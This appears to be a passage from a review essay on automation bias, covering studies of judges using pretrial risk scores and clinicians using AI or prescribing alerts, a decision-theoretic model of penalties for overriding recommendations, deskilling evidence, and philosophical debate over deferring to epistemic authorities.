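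Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for jailing people that the score didn't capture, the simulation understates the increase in reoffending.

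The Virginia tool's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as reassurance about automation bias, and it counts against the fear that judges grow steadily more dependent on a tool. But it does not show that judges used the tool better, because they may have stopped following good recommendations as readily as bad ones.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it useless and a waste of time. Pruss attributes this more to how the courts were organised than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for the reports judges read before sentencing, officials had altered the tool after years of opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it. Algorithm aversion requires having seen a tool err, so the term doesn't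 fit judges who have barely heard of the tool.

### Larger effects outside the trial

Studies without random assignment often find bigger changes. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019) combined 22 such studies in a meta-analysis of risk assessment and incarceration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If half of defendants would have been incarcerated without a tool, that corresponds to about 39% with one, a larger change than their description of it as "small" suggests. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85.

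These numbers are not very reliable. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, along with new rules, training and supervision. Comparing the years before and after cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of these other changes.

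In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county adopted risk scores. Adoption increased release without payment and reduced detention, mostly among poor defendants. The researchers found no increase in violent reoffending before trial, but weak evidence of an increase in nonviolent reoffending.

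The narrow window makes it less likely that slow changes in crime or politics explain the result, but it doesn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the policy that came with it. In Dane County, by contrast, the same officers worked under the same rules in both groups, and only the printout differed. The studies suggest that adopting a tool as part of a reform can change a court considerably, and much more than just giving judges a printout does.

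### Averages that hide opposite effects

Laboratory studies also find modest effects. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) found that participants changed their predictions about defendants in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than people who didn't, but less accurate than the algorithm. Similarly, physicians given good advice from a language model did worse than the model alone. In Green and Chen's study, the algorithm's advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. The participants were members of the public, without a judge's training or responsibility.

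*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) describes an experiment in which 340 judges read a written case about a defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively well off. Some judges also received risk information, which made them less likely to incarcerate the richer defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poorer one. Averaging the results for both defendants would hide much of the effect, because the two changes were in opposite directions.

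The study used a hypothetical case, and the judges had only about a page of information. But it shows that judges can interpret a risk score differently depending on the other facts of a case. Perhaps they saw the score as a reason to control a poor defendant but as a manageable problem in a richer one. A study that reported only the overall incarceration rate would have missed this difference.

Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence of something similar in Dane County, where the PSA may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom they classed as risky. In the raw counts, 21% of women got cash bail without the PSA and 16% with it, compared with 26% and 28% of men. The data included only 400 women, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The PSA does not take sex into account, so if the pattern is real, it came from how the judge used the scores.

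A tool's new errors can also offset its corrections. Suppose it changes 60 decisions in 1,000, correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 30 new ones. The error rate stays the same, but 30 people are worse off because the judge followed the tool. Some of them may have spent weeks in jail because the judge overlooked information in the file. Policymakers may care mainly about the overall error rate, but anyone studying automation bias has to examine the 30 new mistakes.

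### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

After reviewing this literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that it "does not suggest over-reliance" or that judges use automated systems as mental shortcuts. This is well supported as a description of how judges generally behave. Judges overrode a quarter of the PSA's recommendations, so they were not deferring to it wholesale, and the Pennsylvania judges ignored their tool.

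But a high override rate does not show whether a judge checks the recommendations she follows. A judge who overrides a tool whenever the defendant seems likeable, and otherwise follows it without opening the file, might override 30% of its recommendations. If a database error adds another man's missed hearings to a defendant's record, she will miss it unless she happens to like the defendant. Her decisions to follow the tool would show automation bias in its weak form, even though her override rate made her look independent.

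The Angelova study suggests that most judges choose their overrides badly. If so, they probably also follow some bad recommendations, as many clinicians did.

None of the field studies can establish whether judges show automation bias, because that requires knowing whether the judge had access to evidence against the score. Court records show the score and the decision, but rarely whether the file contradicted the score or whether the judge read that part of the file. A direct test would give judges realistic case files, some with a wrong score and a document that exposed the mistake, and compare their decisions with those of judges who received the same files without a score. The experiments with radiologists and physicians used planted errors in roughly this way, but the studies of judges described here did not.

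The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's. In most cases, risk scores have not made judges defer. In the minority of cases where a score does change a decision, nobody yet knows how often the judge was right to change it, and the weak predictions in Dane County give some reason to worry.

### Court orders drafted with AI

Relying on generative AI differs from relying on a risk score because generative AI supplies the text of a decision and the reasons for it. In October 2025, Senator Charles Grassley released letters from two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, about orders they had withdrawn because of serious errors. Neals's opinion attributed false quotations to court decisions, and Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case.

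In New Jersey, an intern used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both judges said the drafts went out before the usual review was complete.

Staff could have found these mistakes by looking up the quoted decisions or reading the list of parties. If they accepted the AI's text without these checks, that fits the weak form of automation bias. The judges apparently did not know that AI had contributed to the drafts, so their mistake was instead to trust their staff and their office's routine. A risk score arrives on a labelled printout, so a judge can decide how much weight to give it, whereas a paragraph by ChatGPT looks the same as one by a clerk.

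Two incidents cannot show how common the problem is, and errors of this kind attract attention because they are easy to prove. A subtly one-sided summary of the evidence would be harder to notice.

Language models can also recommend a decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a model from 2024, the PSA's inputs for each person in the Dane County data and asked it whether to require cash bail. It recommended unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judge imposed it. No judge saw these recommendations, so the comparison measured their quality and not whether judges would rely on them. The model also lacked the police officer's account and everything the lawyers said, and newer models may do better. Still, a judge who deferred to it would have made harsher decisions and had a well-written explanation for each one.

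### Why judges and clinicians may differ

Part of the contrast between the professions probably comes from how researchers have studied them. Researchers often plant errors in the advice they give clinicians and measure what happens, whereas the Dane County trial measured the average effect of all the advice a working tool gave. If Dratsch and colleagues had reported only the average effect of a nearly faultless system, their radiologists might have looked quite safe from automation bias. Clinicians in Kenya also ignored many good recommendations in their daily work, much as judges do. No study covered here has given judges and clinicians matched tasks, so the size of the real difference is unknown.

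Judges also learn less from a risk score than radiologists learn from an image-reading system, because judges already have most of the score's inputs. The Dane County judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of the cases where they were withheld, which is consistent with this explanation. But nobody has tested it, for example by giving some judges a score based on records they could not see.

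Judges may override more because they have more to decide than whether a prediction is right. The Virginia results offer some observational support, since judges there seem to have shown mercy for reasons a prediction would not capture. But this cannot fully explain poor risk judgements. Kleinberg and colleagues chose a setting where the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and the judges still treated people with very different risks the same way.

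The quality of the tools may also affect how much judges rely on them. Many clinicians have used software that is usually right, while judges may notice that defendants with the highest risk scores often return to court as required. Relying little on a weak tool would then be good judgement, and more accurate tools could lead to both better decisions and more automation bias. The studies here do not test this, because they compare tools across courts that differ in many other ways. Fear of blame could also make judges rely on the scores either more or less.

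Lawyers may protect judges from automation bias, and most clinics have no close equivalent. In a bail hearing, one lawyer usually has a reason to attack the recommendation and point out what the score leaves out, whereas a radiologist reading alone has to think of objections herself. This would mainly prevent the weak form of automation bias, in which a person fails to look for contrary evidence, because the lawyer presents that evidence to the judge. This explanation remains untested. Dane County gave the printout to the lawyers whenever it gave it to the commissioner, so the trial could not show what happens when a judge sees a score that nobody in the room is prepared to challenge.

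## How a recommendation displaces a professional's own evidence

A recommendation displaces a piece of evidence if the evidence would have affected the professional's decision without the recommendation but no longer does. For example, a woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, with a swollen calf, the day after a long flight. Without software, her doctor would have ordered a scan for a blood clot in the lung because of the calf. But the software predicts a low risk, so he sends her home, as he would have done if her calf had looked normal.

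This could happen in four ways. The doctor may not examine her leg at all. He may see the swelling but assume the software is more likely to be right. He may think she needs the scan but not order it, because he would have to justify it to a supervisor. Or he may examine the leg and fail to recognise the warning sign, because he is out of practice after years of relying on software. The hospital's records would look the same in all four cases.

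Displacement is not always a mistake. If a scan has already shown that the patient's lungs are clear, her calf adds very little evidence about whether she has a clot in the lung, and a doctor who stops thinking about the calf is not relying too much on the scan. The risk prediction is different because it came from a record that mentioned neither the calf nor the flight.

### Evidence nobody looks for

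Checking a recommendation takes far more time and attention than accepting it. Skitka calls the resulting failure "short-circuited analysis", in which people act on a recommendation before looking for evidence that might confirm or contradict it. The explanation draws on the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can, so it applies even to people who have no special faith in computers.

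Skitka's flight simulation supports the explanation on that last point. Students with the automated aid estimated, on average, that it announced about 81% of the events it should have, when it actually announced 94%. They underrated the aid, yet they still missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce, even though the gauges were on the same screen. But it's not clear that the aid saved them any effort, because they reported working as hard as the students without it and followed the moving target no better.

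The best medical evidence comes from prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees nine written cases, each with a list of drugs to prescribe. Each list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases the software correctly warned about it. In another three it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false warning about a safe one. In the remaining three the students had no alerts.

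The students had easy access to evidence against the wrong alerts. They could use a standard drug reference throughout, and the researchers told them to check every alert against it and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

| Share of students who | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed the dangerous drug, simple case | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| left out a safe drug, simple case | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
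| prescribed the dangerous drug, complex case | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| left out a safe drug, complex case | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

In the simple cases, 4 of the 120 students left out the safe drug when they had no alerts, and 83 did when they saw a false alert against it. Jovchevski and colleagues quote this as a 65.8% increase in commission errors, but it is an increase of 65.8 percentage points, or about twentyfold. Omission errors rose less, from 45.8% to 79.2%, partly because so many students missed the dangerous drug without any software.

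*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) compares how much students used a drug reference with and without alerts, which the 2017 paper does not. Students spent a smaller share of their time looking at drug information when they had alerts. When the alerts were wrong, students who checked less made more errors. The effort explanation predicts both findings, but the second is only a correlation, and students who rarely open a drug reference may also know less about drugs.

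Two other results from 2017 are harder to reconcile with the idea that people skip checks to save effort. If they do, they should skip more checks when checking is laborious. The complex cases had eight drugs instead of three and nearly three times as many facts to consider, but the students followed wrong alerts about as often as in the simple cases. Interrupting them to calculate a dose made no clear difference either. Perhaps the complex cases weren't harder, since students without alerts missed the dangerous drug about as often in both. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about effort.

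A much larger experiment used a duller task and directly varied the effort needed to reject an AI's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's reading of the table. The workers marked each figure as right or wrong, and half also had to type in the correct value for any figure they marked as wrong.

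The workers who had to type in a value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also changed fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the two groups were about equally accurate in a regression that accounted for differences between workers.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a recommendation stops people looking for evidence of their own. Workers typed a correction after they had looked at the table, so the extra effort was in disagreeing, not in checking. The experiment does show that people disagree with a machine less often when disagreeing takes work, and that some of the disagreements they drop would have been wrong. Having to find the right value may also have made some workers look again and realise that the AI's figure was correct. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a chance at a £0.75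 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no detectable difference. That counts against effort being the whole explanation, though the bonus was small and most workers could not expect to win it.

Skipping checks can also be a sensible way to save time. If software is wrong about 2 prescriptions in every 100 and a check takes two minutes, a pharmacist who checks 1,000 prescriptions will spend more than 33 hours finding 20 errors. That is justified if the errors could kill someone, but not if they are trivial. The students in the prescribing experiments had less of an excuse for not checking, because some of the drugs were dangerous and the researchers had told them to check.

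### Evidence seen but discounted

Some people follow a system's recommendation even after looking at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias to overtrust. Jovchevski and colleagues trace this overtrust to the system's reputation and to people's own good experiences with it.

An automated aid's reputation alone can lead people to favor its recommendation over their own evidence. In 2002 research by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why a system fails can apparently make its failures seem excusable.

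A professional can judge a system's accuracy correctly and still discount their own evidence. Suppose software puts the woman's risk of a clot at 2%, which is exactly right for patients with records like hers, and that a swollen calf is five times as common among such patients with a clot as among those without one. Before the examination, the odds of a clot are 1 to 49. After the examination finds the swelling, they are 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%.

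If the hospital scans everyone whose risk is above 5%, she should have a scan. A doctor who sees the swelling and still writes down 2% has not overestimated the software, which was right about patients with her record. He has treated its number as the final answer when it was only a starting point. (Some philosophers argue that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons in this way, but their argument depends on the authority being the better judge of the case.)

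Among experiments, *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) shows most clearly that people act against their own reading of the evidence. In its game, advice from an "AI" raised cooperation from 6% to 44% among participants who had studied the other player's record and expected a refusal.

A wish to save effort cannot easily explain this, because the participants had already examined the record. A general tendency to follow advice can't explain it either, since advice from an "expert" had no significant effect. The advice often left those who followed it worse off and sometimes harmed other people. Still, more than half of these participants kept to their own view. Some of the others may have thought that an AI system had noticed a pattern in the record that they had missed, but that isn't a good reason to change their view.

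Beck and colleagues found a similar link with people's attitudes. About 1,230 of their workers had answered questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who thought well of AI accepted more wrong figures, while the sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more right ones. Workers whose AI began with three wrong figures treated its later figures the same way as workers whose AI began with three right ones, so their trust seems to have formed before the task. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by contrast, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more.

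Effort and trust may matter most in different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early work by Skitka's group, where all the information was easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow a computer against contradictory information. When people had to look for the information, this belief predicted much less, and vigilance mattered more. If this holds generally, effort should be the main problem for a radiologist searching an image for a faint shadow, and trust should be the main problem for a judge who has just heard from a defence lawyer what the risk score leaves out.

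Lyell and colleagues cite two experiments in which people made commission errors after opening all the information they needed to catch the mistake. The researchers called this "looking but not seeing". These people may have understood the information but given it too little weight, or they may have looked at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence to show which of the two usually happens, and a log of what people opened can't distinguish between them.

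### Evidence believed but not acted on

People can also follow a recommendation they disagree with because going against it is risky for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, using the example of a judge who must release or detain a defendant.

Let $p$ be the judge's estimate of the probability that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released. The estimate includes everything she knows, including anything she has learned from the recommendation itself. She can make two kinds of mistake. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble has a cost $c_I$, and releasing someone who does cause trouble has a cost $c_{II}$. The expected cost of detention is therefore $(1-p)c_I$, and the expected cost of release is $p\,c_{II}$. She should release the defendant if release costs no more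 than detention:

$$p\,c_{II} \le (1-p)\,c_I \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

Now suppose the tool recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and he commits a robbery, she suffers an extra penalty $D$, such as a hostile newspaper story. The cost of a release that goes wrong rises to $c_{II} + D$, and her threshold falls:

$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + D}$$

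If $c_I$, $c_{II}$ and $D$ all equal 1, the threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 40%. Without the penalty, the expected loss is 0.4 for release and 0.6 for detention, so she releases him. With the penalty, the expected loss for release rises to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she detains him even though she still thinks he would probably come to court.

McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for a penalty for detaining someone whom the tool recommends releasing. If that penalty is 1 as well, the threshold after a recommendation to release rises to 2/3. The judge then follows the recommendation for every defendant whose risk the judge puts between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the tool recommends detention and a lawyer's evidence lowers the judge's estimate from 60% to 35%. The judge still detains the defendant, because 35% is above the 1/3 threshold, but would have released him if there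 were no penalty for releasing someone against the tool's recommendation. The penalty for wrongly detaining someone is probably much smaller in practice, because nobody finds out that the defendant would have behaved.

The penalty affects uncertain cases most. A judge who is sure a defendant will return to court can ignore a recommendation to detain him, because she doesn't expect anything to go wrong.

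One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples also shows why an overall error rate may hide the problem. The judge and the tool each receive a separate number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the numbers add up to at least 1. The tool recommends detention if its own number is above 1/2. Wrongly detaining a defendant and wrongly releasing one count equally. A judge without the tool makes 250 mistakes per 1,000 cases, and a judge who uses the recommendation without fear of a penalty makes 125.

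If $D$ is 1 for recommendations to detain, the judge makes about 132 mistakes, which is only 7 more and still far fewer than without the tool. About 24 more people are jailed needlessly, while about 17 fewer releases go wrong. A trial that added the two kinds of mistake together would need an enormous number of cases to detect the difference. The outcome can be much worse than in this example. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings with large penalties, judges do better with no recommendations, and they explore tools that withhold recommendations in uncertain cases.

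McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the penalty from the judge's own loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If the recommendation sets the judge's idea of the normal decision, a mistake made by departing from it may feel worse than the same mistake made by following it. Their work is theoretical, so it does not measure how large $D$ is for real judges. But they cite Albright (2023), who isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

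Some evidence suggests that professionals expect a penalty. In a survey, Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted risk assessment tools but preferred to use them said that using them reduced their own professional risk. The survey recorded their preferences and did not observe their decisions in particular cases.

For clinicians, a large part of $D$ is the fear of a malpractice suit. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For the lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

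The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the difference is close to a direct measure of the penalty for overriding a correct alarm. A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false has to consider how a jury would judge her if she were wrong. Calling the patient back for another scan carries no comparable risk. But the participants read short descriptions, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors. The experiment also didn't measure how radiologists react to the threat of a jury.

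Pressure to follow a recommendation can also come from regulators and employers. NarxCare, software that US doctors see when they consider prescribing drugs such as opioids, scores the patient's risk. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on work by the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi, report that doctors who want to prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could face damage to their reputations, professional sanctions or even the loss of their licences. The evidence doctors may set aside under this pressure is often the patient's own account of her pain.

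Pozzi sees this as a possible case of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a person who knows things. Hummel (2026) replies in *Privilege Under Review* that such a charge needs evidence. The usual definition of epistemic injustice requires prejudice, and a doctor who ignores a patient because of automation bias may have no prejudice against her. Giving someone's word less weight can also be right if a well-tested system is more accurate on the point in question.

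Hummel is right to ask for evidence, and the trust explanation needs it too, since a patient's account can deserve less weight than a good score. But his second reply doesn't work for a doctor who fears sanctions. That doctor has considered the score, believes the patient and still thinks she needs the drug. He has already taken the score's accuracy into account, so it can't also justify his acting against his own judgement.

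### Evidence nobody can produce any more

Much of a professional's evidence exists only because they have the skill to produce it. A radiologist's impression that a shadow looks wrong is not written in the file, so if she loses the ability to form that impression, checking the file will not replace it. This kind of displacement develops over months or years, and it affects patients whom the doctor treats without software.

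Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish deskilling, which is losing a skill through disuse, from never having the chance to develop it. The best-known evidence of deskilling from medical AI comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the video during colonoscopies. After that, whether a doctor used the AI depended on the date of the examination.

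The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

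A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study is weak evidence that AI caused it. Nobody randomly assigned centres or doctors to start using AI, so anything else that changed over that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to the workload. The centres did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795. Doctors who are more rushed will miss more. The patients in the later period may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

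Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a growth after thousands of examinations, but it is long enough to get used to a system that draws a box around anything suspicious, and to search less actively when it is off. That would be a lapse of attention, and it might disappear as soon as someone pointed it out. Researchers could test for this by showing doctors recorded colonoscopies before and after they start using AI, and asking them to find every growth. Only doctors who had lost skill should do worse the second time, since all of them would be trying hard.

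Failure to develop a skill is harder to detect than the loss of one, because there is no earlier level to compare with. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed nearly half the dangerous drugs without alerts, and fewer than one in ten with correct alerts. But students who train with alerts from the start may never learn to notice the dangerous drugs themselves. A before-and-after study would find no decline, so researchers would have to compare these students with others who trained without alerts.

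In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught simple copying mistakes in the AI's figures, such as a wrong digit, 82% of the time, but caught mistakes that required understanding the rules for counting emissions 31% of the time. They spent about as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones. Requiring doctors to check every recommendation could likewise achieve little if they no longer knew what to look for.

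The same could happen to judges who stop forming their own view of a defendant's risk. It would be much harder to observe, because judges will never see most of their mistakes about whom to jail, while adenomas that a doctor missed can turn up in a later examination.

### Telling the causes apart

A record of the recommendation and the decision can't show why a professional followed the system. Researchers would also need to know what evidence the professional looked at and what they believed, before and after they saw the recommendation.

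| What happened to the evidence | Did the person look at it? | Their own estimate | What should change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked for it | No | Close to the system's | Putting the evidence in front of them |
| They discounted it | Yes | Against the system at first, then close to it | Presenting the advice as a colleague's, or stating how accurate the system is |
| They believed it but did not act on it | Yes | Against the system throughout | Removing the penalty for disagreeing |
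| They could no longer recognise it | Yes | Never against the system | Retraining, but not more time or a second look |

Prescribing software can log whether a doctor opened the drug reference. If she didn't, the evidence in it could not affect her decision, but the log doesn't show whether she was saving effort or trusted the alert so much that checking seemed pointless. An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying how long a check takes and how accurate people believe the system is. If longer checks increase errors even among people who think the system is poor, they are saving effort. Trust contributes to errors if people make more of them when they believe the system is more accurate, even when a check takes one second.

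Fear of a penalty is the easiest cause to test for, because it changes decisions without changing beliefs. A court could ask a judge to write down her estimate of a defendant's risk after she has seen the score. If she repeatedly writes 40% and detains people at that level only when the tool recommends it, she isn't deferring to its prediction. Only researchers could be allowed to see the estimates, or the same fear would give her a reason to adjust them too.

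McLaughlin and Spiess's model also predicts that if a judge mainly fears blame for releasing someone, recommendations to be strict will influence her more than recommendations to be lenient. The counts from Dane County are ambiguous. Seeing the PSA reduced the judge's disagreement with recommendations for cash bail by 8.3 percentage points and with recommendations for a signature bond by 3.5 points. As a share of the original disagreement, though, the second drop is larger, at 23% compared with 15%. A judge who simply learned from the scores could also have produced these numbers.

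## Preemptive reasons and the case for deferring to an authority

Some philosophers argue that when someone is a good enough judge of a matter, other people should let that person's judgement displace their own evidence. On their view, the judgement is a preemptive reason, which replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of adding to them. Their opponents hold the total evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is one weighty reason to be combined with one's own. The authorities in this debate are usually people, such as doctors and teachers, though Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, allows that instruments can have authority in a derivative sense.

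### Raz's arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the idea of preemptive reasons to explain, among other things, how an order differs from a request. A friend's request gives someone a new reason to act, which they may weigh against all their others. An order from a legitimate authority also gives them a reason to leave some of that weighing aside. Raz's main illustration was an arbitrator. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, explains how the parts of the account fit together.

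Suppose a builder has laid a floor badly, and he and his customer agree to let an arbitrator decide how much he should refund. The customer points to the cracks, and the builder complains that the customer kept changing the plans. The arbitrator orders a refund of £600. The builder now has a reason to pay £600. He also has a reason not to act on his own opinion of the cracks and the changes, even if he still thinks £400 would be fair. A reason not to act on certain other reasons is called an exclusionary reason. The arbitrator's decision is a preemptive reason because it gives the builder both a reason to pay and an exclusionary reason.

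Raz's theory of authority has three main theses. Under the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. The arbitrator therefore has to consider the cracks and the changes of plan. Her decision can still bind the builder if she weighs them badly, but not if she ignores them and tosses a coin.

*Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes Raz's normal justification thesis, which is about what makes an authority legitimate. According to the thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over another person is to show that this person would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by following the authority's directives than by following those reasons directly. In a dispute between a builder and a customer, for example, an impartial arbitrator will probably get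 closer to a fair sum than either of them would, because each favours themselves.

According to the preemption thesis, a directive "should exclude and take the place of some of" a person's other reasons, rather than simply being added to them. Suppose an arbitrator orders a builder to pay a refund, having already allowed for changes to the plans. If the builder then deducts £100 because of those changes, he counts them twice.

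A directive replaces only the reasons it was meant to reflect. If the builder has to drive an injured neighbour to hospital on the day the refund is due, he has a reason to pay late that the arbitrator never considered, and her decision does not replace it.

Raz also allows people to keep thinking about the question. The builder can go over the arguments for £400 as often as he likes, provided he does not act on them. In *The deliberative and epistemic dimension of legitimate authoritative directives*, Hatzistavrou argues that a legitimate directive also rules out reopening the question with a willingness to change course, but still allows going over the arguments out of curiosity.

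### From orders to beliefs

In a 2012 book, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from actions to beliefs. An epistemic authority is a source in a substantially better position than oneself to get the truth on some matter. (As Jäger notes, someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.) Zagzebski holds that if an authority believes something, that is a reason to believe it too, and this reason replaces one's other reasons relevant to the question.

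She gives two tests for treating someone as an authority. A person should do so if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to get the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves. They should also do so if the belief they would take from the authority is more likely to survive their own careful reflection.

In Raz's account, authorities issue directives, but in Zagzebski's they need not say anything. In one of her examples, someone who can't find a lecture room follows a group going to the same lecture. McMyler doubts that this is authority at all, since a person who copies a neighbour's gardening is not obeying the neighbour. This dispute is mostly about the word "authority", because the person may be right to trust the group either way. A more important difference is that Raz's directive replaces some of a person's reasons, while Zagzebski's thesis, as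 she words it, covers all the reasons relevant to the belief.

Raz's own position on expert advice is less clear. In a 2009 paper, he wrote that people benefit from such advice only if they let it preempt their own assessment of the evidence. But Moore notes that Raz apparently changed his mind a year later about whether advice gives exclusionary reasons.

Arnon Keren, whose work Jäger summarises, argues for preemption from the nature of trust. A person who tells us something invites us to take their word for it, and trusting them means lowering our guard. Checking the timetable after a friend says that the train leaves at 6:10 is a precaution against being misled. Keren thinks that weighing our own evidence against what someone tells us is the same kind of precaution, so people who fully trust a speaker set their own evidence aside. Jäger replies that this shows what full trust involves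 but not when it is rational, and that people can lower their guard without dropping it completely. Both replies seem right, so the case for preemption needs some reason to think that full trust gives better results.

### The track-record argument

Raz and Zagzebski supply that reason with an argument about track records. It can be set out in five steps:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than the layperson.
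2. A layperson who always adopts the authority's answer will be right as often as the authority.
3. A layperson who weighs the authority's answer against their own reasons will sometimes reach a different answer.
4. When the layperson's answer differs from the authority's, it is more likely to be wrong than right.
5. Weighing therefore makes the layperson less accurate than adopting the authority's answer every time.

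Suppose an authority answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson answers 70 correctly. Their errors are independent, so whether one gets a question wrong has no bearing on whether the other does.

| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority right | 63 | 27 |
| Authority wrong | 7 | 3 |

The layperson and the authority disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right about 27 of them. If the layperson always defers, she gets 90 questions right. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets only 80 right on average, so the argument for deferring works so far.

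The fourth step is true of the disagreements as a whole, but it may not be true of every subset. Suppose the layperson overrides the authority on seven well-chosen questions and is right about five of them. She gains five correct answers and loses two, which brings her total to 93. Overriding increases her total whenever her overrides are right more often than they are wrong.

That is hard because she is right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, or about one in five. To do better by overriding, she needs some sign that is about four times as common when she is right as when she is wrong. Suppose she feels very sure only twice as often when she is right as when she is wrong. She would still be wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements in which she felt very sure.

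The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third step, because a person who weighs reasons well doesn't choose sides at random. If the layperson knows only the two track records, she will put the authority's chance of being right in any disagreement at 27 in 34, or 79%, and side with the authority every time, so she too will get 90 right. Raz's claim that he could reach the authority's level "only by allowing the authority's judgment to preempt mine altogether" is therefore too strong. The figures are evidence only against weighing reasons badly. That is still a practical argument for deferring, since few people know either track record and it is easy to overrate one's own.

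Both methods give the same answers here but different levels of confidence. When the layperson and the authority agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, or 95%. When they disagree, the authority is right 79% of the time. A layperson who replaced her own judgement with the authority's would be 90% confident every time, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree.

Defenders of preemption argue that a layperson should not weigh her own reasons against an authority's. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, explains their reasoning with an authority who is 78% confident of something. If a layperson's own reasons point the other way, giving them any weight will put her confidence below 78%. If the authority is more likely than she is to have the right figure, she has moved away from it.

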